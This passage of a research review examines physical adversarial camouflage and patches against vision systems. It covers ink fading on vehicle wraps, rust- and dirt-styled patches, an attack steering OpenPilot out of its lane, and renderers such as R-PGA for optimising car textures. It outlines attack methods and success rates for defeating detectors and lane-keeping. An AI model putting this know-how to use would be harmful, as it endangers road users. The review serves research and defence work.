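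Converting the 216 hours into outdoor years would require the total ultraviolet dose. The samples did not change at a steady rate. Solid black printed in a single layer had barely changed after 72 hours, but by 216 hours the varnished samples had changed a great deal, so a shorter test would have badly underestimated the problem. Varnished samples mostly changed more, even though people apply varnish partly for protection. The varnish started out yellowish and the lamp bleached it, which probably explains much of the change in the palest prints. Many wraps have a film laminate instead of this varnish and may behave differently.

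The amount of ink also affects fading. Kašiković, Milošević and colleagues, in *Print Quality of Ink Jet Printed PVC Foils*, printed cyan, magenta, yellow and black in one to five layers and found that the single layers faded most. The vinyl they used has a rated outdoor life of up to two years. 3M (2022) expects one of its printable films to last five years, but that figure is for unprinted film on a flat, vertical surface. A bonnet is nearly horizontal, so it gets more midday sun.

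### When one ink fades first

The inks in a print fade at different rates. Kline (2006), in *Multi-Variant analysis of real-world environmental variables affecting image fading*, left inkjet prints outdoors on three materials and found that uncoated vinyl held its colours best and that cyan was the least stable ink on coated vinyl. Kline (2007), in *Multi-Variant Analysis of Real-World Environmental Variables Affecting Image Fading*, derived formulas for predicting the change on uncoated vinyl, but for only two of the ten patches. The change in cyan depended on the ultraviolet index and the number of weeks outdoors, while the change in the bare vinyl depended on temperature and the number of weeks.

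A simple model treats fading as a loss of ink. If an ink layer reflects a fraction *T* of the light in some colour channel when new, and a share *s* of the ink remains, the layer reflects roughly

$$T_{\text{aged}} = T^{\,s}$$

The cyan ink in the earlier example reflected 10% of red light, 55% of green and 80% of blue. With half the ink gone, it would reflect 32%, 74% and 89%. Next to bare white material, its contrast in the red channel would drop from 0.82 to 0.52, while a magenta stripe on the same door might look almost new. White balance can't correct this, because only the areas with cyan ink have changed.

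In principle, a simulator could use measured fading instead of this formula. Nazdar, an ink maker, has introduced colour profiles that predict how outdoor inkjet prints will age. A researcher could apply such a profile to a camouflage and render it as it is predicted to look after one or three years.

### Scratches and peeling

Sunlight also damages the film itself. The trade magazine Screen Printing lists chalking, cracking and lifting edges among the common effects of ultraviolet light on adhesive films. Chalking leaves a pale powder on the surface, so the dust formula can model it. If powder of albedo 0.80 covered a fifth of the surface, the stripes' contrast would be 0.52.

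How fast plastic weathers depends on climate. *Outdoor Performance of Plastics* reports old exposure tests in which polyethylene films became brittle in about a year, first in Arizona, then in Florida, then in Washington. Vinyl is a different plastic, so the order of the locations is more useful here than the timing.

Simulating missing pieces requires a mask that switches from the texture to the car's own paint. Unlike fine dust, a missing piece several centimetres wide leaves the rest of the pattern at full contrast, but it removes some of the pattern's shapes and adds its own outline. A lifted edge also casts a small shadow, which a flat texture can't reproduce.

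### Damage as the attack

In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) modelled wear in detail, but they did so to attack a classifier. They collected 2,272 pictures of damaged traffic signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones, and trained an image-to-image network, StarGAN-v2, to turn a clean sign into a damaged one. A list of numbers called a style code controls the damage, which can include cracks, rust, peeling paint, fading and dirt.

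The attack searches for a style code that makes a classifier misclassify the sign. It starts with random damage, tries 30 variations of the code, and keeps the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label. If none of them changes the predicted label, it allows larger variations and tries again, for up to 15 rounds. It needs only the classifier's confidence scores.

The attack succeeded on an average of 91.4% of signs in one dataset and 93.3% in another across eight classifiers. The classifiers misclassified about 10% of clean signs in the first dataset and 4% in the second. Damage designed for one classifier also worked on the others, on average 45% to 64% of the time in the first dataset and 28% to 41% in the second.

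A classifier trained without damaged examples still read 90.1% of signs with real damage correctly, so these rates don't mean that worn signs usually fool classifiers. The attack can try up to 450 versions of the damage on each sign, while weather produces only one, which isn't chosen to fool the classifier. Irshad and colleagues don't report how often the random damage succeeds before the search begins, which would be the most informative control.

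The paper describes the attack as damage that emerges passively over time, but the researchers didn't age any signs. For the physical test, they printed a clean and a "damaged" 50 km/h sign on an inkjet printer and photographed them indoors and outdoors. The classifier misread the damaged sign in the examples shown, but the paper gives no success rate. A print of rust has the colours of rust but not its roughness or relief. The paper lists changes in damage over time among the things its method doesn't model.

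The study shows that classifiers are vulnerable to carefully chosen damage, but it didn't test whether damage would weaken an adversarial texture already on a sign, since none of its signs had one. The damage generator might help answer that question by putting hundreds of kinds of wear on a sign with an adversarial sticker. The generator would need checking first, because a network trained on ordinary signs might erase or redraw an unfamiliar pattern.

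The generator is already useful for defence. Adding its damaged signs to the training data raised accuracy on real damaged signs from 90.1% to 95.4%, while using ordinary image corruptions instead raised it to 93.4%.

### Patches disguised as rust and road dirt

Other attackers make patches look like dirt or rust so they seem less suspicious. In *Rust-Style Patch*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave patches a rust texture and placed them on the parts of an object that most influenced the detector's output. The patches hid 95.7% of objects in everyday photographs and 78.2% in aerial images. Printed versions succeeded 70.6% of the time indoors and 65.3% outdoors. The rate was 22.0% without the steps that prepared the patches for physical conditions.

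The results don't include an unoptimised rust pattern, so they can't show how a detector would respond to ordinary rust. Shrestha and colleagues also point out that looking like rust and being printable are separate requirements.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of disguise on the road against OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane. The patch looks like a repaired strip of asphalt with pale stains. It uses only greys, keeps every stain darker than the lane markings and changes at most half of its area. In 80 scenarios built from real driving footage, patches 24 to 36 metres long pushed the simulated car out of its lane at least 97.5% of the time, taking about 0.9 seconds on average.

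They also printed a road and a patch on paper at 1:12 scale and filmed them with OpenPilot's camera. OpenPilot steered 24.5° to the left with the patch and 0.9° to the right without it. The effect persisted at 12 light levels, from 15 to 1,210 lux.

But the stains were ink on a clean paper road. On a real road, tyres would leave rubber and dust on the patch. The pattern already has low contrast, since the default version changes the road's pixel values by about 3% of the full range on average and 20% at most. A layer of real dirt could therefore hide the imitation dirt, but none of these results measures how much real dirt that would take.

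### The same print, months later

No published study appears to test an adversarial texture before and after leaving it outdoors for weeks or months. Yuan and Zhang's list of what a physical patch must survive includes printing, camera capture, and changes in viewpoint, distance, light and sensor noise, but not dirt or ageing. Du and colleagues considered seasonal changes in the optimisation, but not by leaving a patch outside.

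The closest thing to a test over time is a five-day observation in *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024). The paper describes an attack that paints a sign with transparent ink, which glows under an ultraviolet lamp and makes a classifier misread the sign. The researchers tracked how visible the unlit ink was. It smeared and became easier to see, but remained invisible from passing vehicles. They did not track whether the attack still worked.

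Indirect evidence suggests that the type of damage matters. In Shao's digital tests, a constant colour shift barely weakened patches, while blur weakened them most. Uniform fading resembles the colour shift. Smearing is closer to the blur, which Shao used partly to imitate smudging, though real smears affect only parts of a print.

Sato and colleagues tried to stop their own attack with noise, blurring and JPEG compression. As long as these filters were mild enough not to disturb normal lane-keeping, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. This is limited evidence of durability because the filters change the whole image and had to leave the lane markings readable, while dirt on the patch alone could degrade it further without obscuring the markings.

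The nearest evidence on missing pieces comes from tests of patch size. When Deng and colleagues reduced the share of the target that their patch covered from 13.5% to 10.2%, attack success fell from 95.7% to 61.5%, and at 6.0% coverage it was 7.7%. Sato and colleagues got 100% success with a 36-metre patch and 66% with a 12-metre one. A patch that is only just big enough could therefore fail if it lost a modest part of its area. A torn patch might do worse than one designed to be small, because it wasn't optimised for the loss, or better, if the missing part contributed little.

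A direct test would mostly take time. Researchers could put an adversarial print and an unoptimised one on the same car and photograph both every month, before and after washing. The photographs taken after washing would show the effect of fading and wear, and comparing them with those taken before washing would show the effect of dirt.

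## Modelling material and light while the texture is optimised

Several recent attack papers model gloss, shading and changing light while optimising the texture, and report stronger attacks. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from this modelling, because each paper also changed other things and most of the scores come from CARLA, which only approximates materials and light.

### A car built from soft ellipsoids

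R-PGA's renderer doesn't use a mesh of triangles. Lou and colleagues rebuild the car from pictures taken all around it, as a cloud of soft, partly transparent ellipsoids. The technique is called 3D Gaussian splatting, because the density of each ellipsoid follows a Gaussian curve:

$$g(x) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)\right)$$

Here μ is the centre of the ellipsoid, and Σ sets its size, shape and orientation. To render an image, the program projects each Gaussian onto the image plane as a blurred ellipse and blends the ellipses according to their opacity. Every step is differentiable, so a detector's gradient can be backpropagated to the individual Gaussians.

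In ordinary splatting, each Gaussian has a colour that depends on the viewing direction. The program stores this colour as coefficients, usually 16 per colour channel, of spherical harmonics, which are smooth functions on a sphere. These coefficients can reproduce a highlight on the bonnet without a model of light by making the Gaussians there brighter when seen from one side. The stored colour therefore includes the lighting at the time of the photographs.

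This gives an attack a freedom that no sticker has. Suppose the colour of a point on the door is

$$c = 0.30 + 0.25\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the viewing direction and the front of the car. The point has a brightness of 0.55 from the front and 0.05 from the rear. The optimiser can change the 0.25 as easily as the 0.30, so it can paint one pattern for cameras ahead of the car and a different one for cameras behind it. A matt print has one colour at that point, and printing the average would lose both patterns. PGA, the conference version of R-PGA, had this fault.

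R-PGA replaces the coefficients with an albedo, a roughness, a metallic value and a surface normal. An environment map, which is an image of the light arriving from every direction, supplies the direct light. The renderer also estimates the light that bounces between parts of the car and accounts for parts that block light from others. Highlights still move with the camera, but the material and the light now determine how they look. The attack changes only the albedo, so it has to find one pattern that works from all sides.

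### Relighting the street as well

Lou and colleagues first tried to recover materials for the whole scene, but the reconstruction failed because the edges of the scene appeared in too few pictures and errors in shape, material and light made one another worse. They therefore relight only the car and use an image-translation model to repaint the background to match, based on the original picture, the relit car and the new environment map.

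The model learned from 21,600 pairs of CARLA images showing 18 vehicles at dusk, at night, and under harsh sun, ordinary sun and cloud. These conditions do not include fog, one of the six types of weather in R-PGA's tests.

The formula for the car itself has an odd consequence:

$$I_{\text{car}} = I_{\text{relit}} \odot M_{\text{texture}} + I_{\text{original}} \odot (M_{\text{car}} - M_{\text{texture}})$$

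The first mask covers the area to be camouflaged. Everything else on the car, such as the windows and wheels, comes from the original picture and keeps its lighting. As written, the formula can therefore put a door lit for night next to a window photographed at noon. Lou and colleagues do not mention correcting this mismatch.

### Sampling the hard cases more often

Lou and colleagues also noticed that three earlier camouflages failed from similar camera angles despite their different patterns. They attribute this to the car's shape and its uncamouflaged parts. EOT normally samples easy and hard conditions equally often, so R-PGA samples the hard ones more often.

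It divides the camera positions and environment maps into bins and keeps a difficulty score *s* for each bin. After each visit, the new score is half the old score plus half the current loss. The chance of drawing bin *i* is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 1$$

All scores start at 10, which pushes the optimiser to explore. If a bin has a loss of 0.5 on its first visit, its score drops to 5.25, and any bin still at 10 is then about 115 times as likely to be sampled as that one.

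Later on, the preference may be mild, but the paper's formulas allow two readings of the loss. If the loss is the detector's confidence in one image, it lies between 0 and 1, so the hardest bin is at most *e* (about 2.7) times as likely as the easiest. If it is the sum over a batch of eight images, the ratio could reach almost 3,000.

Lou and colleagues prove that this sampling amounts to gradient descent on a smooth approximation of the worst loss, and that the approximation exceeds the true worst loss by at most τ log *M* for *M* bins. With 1,000 bins, that margin is 6.9, so the guarantee is correct but almost useless for a loss between 0 and 1. The proof also uses the current losses, whereas the program uses running averages of past ones.

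### Reading R-PGA's ablation

In an ablation, Lou and colleagues separately removed the relightable reconstruction, the "hybrid rendering" that repaints the background, and the hard-condition sampling to measure what each contributed. They optimised every version against YOLOv3 and tested it on six detectors in CARLA. The table shows AP@0.5 for three of the detectors and the average of all six.

| Version | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | PVT | Average of six |
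|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 0.5251 | 0.6270 | 0.7312 | 0.6303 |
| PGA | 0.0318 | 0.1530 | 0.3382 | 0.1573 |
| R-PGA without relighting | 0.0823 | 0.1025 | 0.3445 | 0.1261 |
| R-PGA without hybrid rendering | 0.0681 | 0.1545 | 0.2902 | 0.1073 |
| R-PGA without hard-condition sampling | 0.0645 | 0.0866 | 0.2881 | 0.0968 |
| Full R-PGA | 0.0227 | 0.0565 | 0.2521 | 0.0677 |

(The paper prints 0.6126 as the plain car's average, but its six scores average 0.6303. Similar slips affect most of the older camouflages, though not R-PGA or its ablation.)

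Relighting mattered most of the three components, but the attack was strong even without it. Full R-PGA lowered the average score by 0.563 relative to the plain car, and the version without relighting lowered it by 0.504, about 90% as much. That version also beat RAUCA-E2E, which averaged 0.140 across its six scores and was the best earlier method outside Lou and colleagues' work.

The remaining 0.058 can't be attributed to physical modelling alone either, because Lou and colleagues don't say what replaced the relightable reconstruction when they removed it. If they used ordinary splatting, the removal also brought back the fault that lets a pattern differ between views. Fixing that fault doesn't require gloss or an environment map. FCA's simple mesh renderer never had it, because each point on the texture has one colour. The ablation doesn't include a version with a single albedo per Gaussian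 and constant, even light, which would have separated the two explanations.

The three losses can't be read as shares of the improvement from PGA to R-PGA, because they add up to 0.127 and the whole improvement is only 0.090. The components may work better together than apart, or PGA may have had strengths of its own. On YOLOv3, PGA beat every version of R-PGA that lacked a component. PGA also prepared for bad cases differently, using small changes to the pixels, so it isn't the same as R-PGA without the three components.

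Lou and colleagues report no repeated runs, which makes the smaller differences hard to judge. They also give only averages for the ablation, so the results don't show whether hard-condition sampling improved the worst cases, as it was meant to.

Better optimisation alone can bring large gains. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) introduced GCAC, which concentrates on the optimisation process. Its six scores in the R-PGA test average 0.194, compared with 0.235 for GRAC, which models the lighting and also reweights its gradients.

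The RAUCA experiment described earlier isolated the effect of light better, because it only added or removed the network that transfers Unreal's lighting. Adding the network produced a large gain in varied weather, which is good evidence that matching the light can matter a great deal, at least when the test images also come from CARLA.

### A better match to which world?

Lou and colleagues criticise earlier work for relying on coarse simulators such as CARLA, but they also used CARLA images to reconstruct the car, train the background model and run the digital test. They say this allowed a fair comparison with simulator-based methods, and their method can also start from real photographs. However, a renderer fitted to CARLA's car should do well on that car, whether or not the car's paint looks real.

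The physical test on a toy car could have resolved this objection, but it left out PGA, the closest relative without relighting, and the ablated versions of R-PGA. The full R-PGA's lead over other teams' camouflages on the toy may therefore come from relighting, from the hard-condition sampling, or from something else in the optimisation.

Another problem is that the material is fitted to the surface the camera saw. On an unwrapped car, that surface is clear-coated paint, which the attacker will later cover with film. Lou and colleagues mention marking the target area with stickers, for example red ones. If the markers and the final print used the same film, the fitted roughness could be about right. But Lou and colleagues don't report using the same film, and markers in CARLA may only change the colour of the car's existing material.

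Metallic paint shows what can go wrong. Renderers of this kind usually set the head-on reflection to

$$F_0 = 0.04\,(1 - m) + m\rho$$

where *m* is the metallic value and ρ the albedo, and multiply the diffuse part by 1 − *m*. Suppose the fit gives *m* = 0.5 for the paint. Take the shaded bonnet from the earlier examples, with stripes of albedo 0.05 and 0.60 and a mirrored patch of sky at 8,000 cd/m². Seen head-on, the optimiser expects about 440 and 3,515 cd/m² from the two stripes, a contrast of 0.78. A smooth vinyl print with *m* = 0 would give 479 and 2,230, a contrast of 0.65. At 75° from the normal, the optimiser expects 0.38 and the vinyl gives 0.29. The optimiser would rely on contrast that the print doesn't have.

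Photographs also leave the overall brightness of the material uncertain, because a diffuse surface under twice the light looks the same as one with twice the albedo. If the fit makes the light twice as strong as it really is, the car's panels get half their true albedo. A new stripe with an optimised albedo of 0.60 would then look as bright as a surface of albedo 1.2 under the real light, which no print can match. CARLA's materials are accessible, so Lou and colleagues could have compared the fitted values with the actual ones, but they report no such check. The R-PGA loss also has no term for printable colours, so printing introduces a further error.

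### Realistic surroundings for a simply lit pattern

*Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) attributes weak physical results partly to training images that don't look real enough and partly to poor methods for getting a camouflage onto an actual car. Its method, PAV-Camou, uses a simpler differentiable renderer to draw the adversarial area, without directional or point lights, and physically based rendering to draw the rest of the car.

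Under such even light, the stripes keep their contrast of 0.85 from every angle. The optimisation accounts for how the pattern works beside realistic windows and bodywork, but not for how it looks under a reflected sky or a low sun. Physically based rendering could therefore improve PAV-Camou without making it more robust to gloss.

Its ablation is unusual because the team ran it on a physical model car. Removing the physically based renderer weakened the attack about as much as removing an adjustment to the UV map that corrects how the flat texture maps onto the curved body. *ACTIVE* also gained a lot from better projection, so light does not explain every improvement in a new renderer.

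The published percentages are consistent with a sample of about 88 frames per version. With that many frames, a 50% success rate has a 95% margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, and more if neighbouring frames tend to succeed or fail together, so the test can detect large effects but can't rank two similar ones.

### Adjustable lamps, and a much better texture generator

Li and colleagues (2024) optimised their camouflage, FPA, in a renderer that randomises lights and materials. Reflectivity varies as described earlier, and each training image is lit by a point light, a directional light or uniform global light, with an intensity between 0.2 and 5. In their 2026 journal version, they credit this variety with making the texture robust to real-world changes.

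The experiments in the 2024 version suggest that FPA's strength has a different cause, the diffusion model that produces its texture. A diffusion model is an image generator that turns noise into pictures in steps. Li and colleagues compared textures made this way with textures made by ordinary gradient optimisation of the pixels. Both covered the whole car and attacked YOLOv5. The values are AP@0.5 in simulated scenes.

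| Texture | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 0.898 | 0.979 | 0.839 |
| Random noise | 0.672 | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| FCA | 0.265 | 0.563 | 0.545 |
| RAUCA | 0.209 | 0.148 | 0.441 |
| FPA with gradient optimisation | 0.527 | 0.493 | 0.605 |
| FPA with diffusion model | 0.159 | 0.088 | 0.319 |

With ordinary optimisation, FPA was only slightly better than random noise on Faster R-CNN, and it was weaker than FCA on two of the three detectors, even though FCA's renderer has neither gloss nor adjustable materials. Random lamps and materials therefore weren't enough to make a strong attack, and most of FPA's advantage appeared only with the diffusion model.

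The comparison with FCA isn't quite fair. Li and colleagues rendered FCA and RAUCA with each method's own type of neural renderer, so FCA's texture was never shown with the gloss that might have hidden it. This is another reason not to treat the table as a ranking of realism.

No experiment in the 2024 version fixes the light or the material during optimisation while keeping everything else the same. It does include an ablation of the loss, in which YOLOv5 scored 0.226 with the attack term alone, 0.534 with a smoothness term added, 0.281 with the non-printability score added instead, and 0.088 with both. Constraints normally weaken an attack, and each of these did so alone, so it is strange that together they strengthened it. The terms may interact, or the result may vary a lot from run to run. If it does vary that much, an ablation with one run per version could easily hide a real effect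 the size of R-PGA's 0.058 or produce a spurious one.

### The same old attacks in a new renderer

A more direct test keeps an attack's method and changes only its renderer. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* comes close. Its renderer, OPDR, uses a BRDF to compute both direct light and light reflected off the surroundings. For every training image, the program records the car's position and the lighting from CARLA, then renders the new texture under the same conditions.

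The team re-optimised the textures of several older attacks in OPDR. These attacks' success rates rose, although the team's own attack still had a higher one. Because the loss functions stayed the same, this is decent evidence that the renderer affects the result.

OPDR also makes the renderer's gradients smoother. In a standard renderer, a pixel switches abruptly from car to background at an edge, which gives no useful gradient there. OPDR softens these edges, blends surfaces that overlap in depth and interpolates between texture pixels. These changes can help an optimiser even on a perfectly matt car in constant light. Comparing OPDR with a version that has a constant BRDF and the same smooth gradients would show what the reflections add.

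The paper's ablation removes three loss terms and two training aids, but not the renderer. Each removal weakens the attack. Without the penalty on abrupt colour changes, success against convolutional detectors drops from 82.1% to 67.9%. The paper's main improvement is to optimise the texture against several detectors at once, known as an ensemble. The versions that attacked only one detector used the same renderer and still did poorly against detectors with very different designs, so realistic lighting doesn't by itself stop a texture from depending on the quirks of one model.

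The team also printed the camouflage on matt, aluminised plastic film and put it on a 1:18 model car. Success rates were 66% to 73%, about 10 points below those in CARLA. The team attributes the drop to differences between CARLA's scenes and the photographed ones. The film may have contributed too, since the paper doesn't report fitting the renderer to it. The small gap is encouraging, but the car, distances and backgrounds all changed, so the two averages could be close partly by luck.

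Some of the same researchers took a similar approach for aerial cameras. *Fully Covered Adversarial Camouflage Against Remote Sensing Detection* (2025) combines a physics-based renderer with a new training scheme. Its camouflage reduced average precision on detectors not used for training by a further 18.4% on average compared with earlier methods. This figure reflects the renderer and the training scheme together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

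### Unreal for the picture, Mitsuba for the gradient

UNDREAM avoids a choice between an accurate engine and a differentiable one by using both. As Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, describe it, Unreal Engine 5 renders the scene with the current texture, and the detector runs on that image. Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer that traces rays of light, then converts the gradient for the image into a gradient for the texture. The program updates the texture, puts it back into Unreal and repeats. In symbols,

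$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial T} \approx \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial I}\right|_{I = I_{\text{Unreal}}} \cdot \frac{\partial I_{\text{Mitsuba}}}{\partial T}$$

where *T* is the texture, *I* the image and L the loss. Xu and colleagues used a similar trick for printing.

The conversion from Unreal to Mitsuba covers the position, rotation and scale of the camera and objects, as well as the texture. The published steps don't mention copying lights or materials. This gap is less serious than it seems because gloss is part of *b* in the formula *p* = *aρ* + *b*, and the derivative with respect to the albedo is *a*. Mitsuba can leave out a highlight without distorting its part of the gradient, since the detector has already run on an Unreal image that contains the highlight.

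Shadows are different because they change *a*. If a door gets an eighth of the full sunlight, its pixels respond only an eighth as strongly to a change in albedo. A Mitsuba scene without the shadow would give that view eight times too much weight. Each pixel's gradient keeps the correct sign, since *a* is never negative, but the optimiser could favour the wrong frame when two frames push the texture in opposite directions. Mitsuba would also pass gradients through areas that Unreal overexposes to pure white, where a small change in the texture has no effect.

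In UNDREAM's demonstration, an attack on the DETR detector reduced mean average precision from 100% to 14.3% when the texture could take any colour. (The text gives 6.9%, which doesn't appear in the results table.) UNDREAM includes an example of a patch that failed after being optimised outside the simulator, but doesn't compare optimisation inside and outside the simulator on the same scenes. It also doesn't vary the material or light while holding the attack fixed. UNDREAM makes such experiments possible, and its results so far show that the loop between the two renderers works.

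### A stronger attack is not a more realistic render

Even if one of these papers had included a perfect ablation, with many runs and only the lighting changed, a stronger attack would not show that the lighting was realistic. Random variation often helps an optimiser whatever its source. *ACTIVE*'s random image changes, for example, strengthened its attack without modelling any material.

A useful control would therefore be to optimise the texture under light that varies just as much but doesn't match the scene. In R-PGA, one could rotate the environment map for the car but not the background, so that the sun lights the car from one side and the street from another. The car would still be lit by the same lamps and skies, over the same range of brightness. If the resulting camouflage worked as well on a real car as the correctly lit one, the benefit would come mostly from varied light rather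 than accurate light.

A realistic renderer can make an attack look weaker. Ordinary Gaussian splatting would make an attack look very effective in its own images, because it could show each camera a different pattern designed for that view. A printed pattern can't do this, so removing that freedom should raise the detector's score in the renderer and bring it closer to the score on a photograph. Suppose one renderer predicts an AP@0.5 of 0.05 for its camouflage, another predicts 0.25 for its own, and both camouflages score 0.30 when printed. The attacks are equally strong, but the second renderer predicts the printed result much more accurately.

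Realism needs to be measured separately. Researchers could print a plain sheet, a random pattern and a few camouflages, photograph them on a car under recorded lighting, and render the same views. The better renderer is the one whose images get detector scores closest to those of the photographs across all the patterns, including those that don't fool the detector.

R-PGA would be a good place to start, because its ablated versions already exist. Lou and colleagues took about 1,200 photographs per camouflage on their toy car, so printing and photographing the full version and the three ablated ones would take about 4,800 photographs. They could also fit the roughness to a blank piece of the film they print on and, if the film is ordinary vinyl, hold the metallic value at zero. The optimiser would then at least model the surface that ends up on the car.
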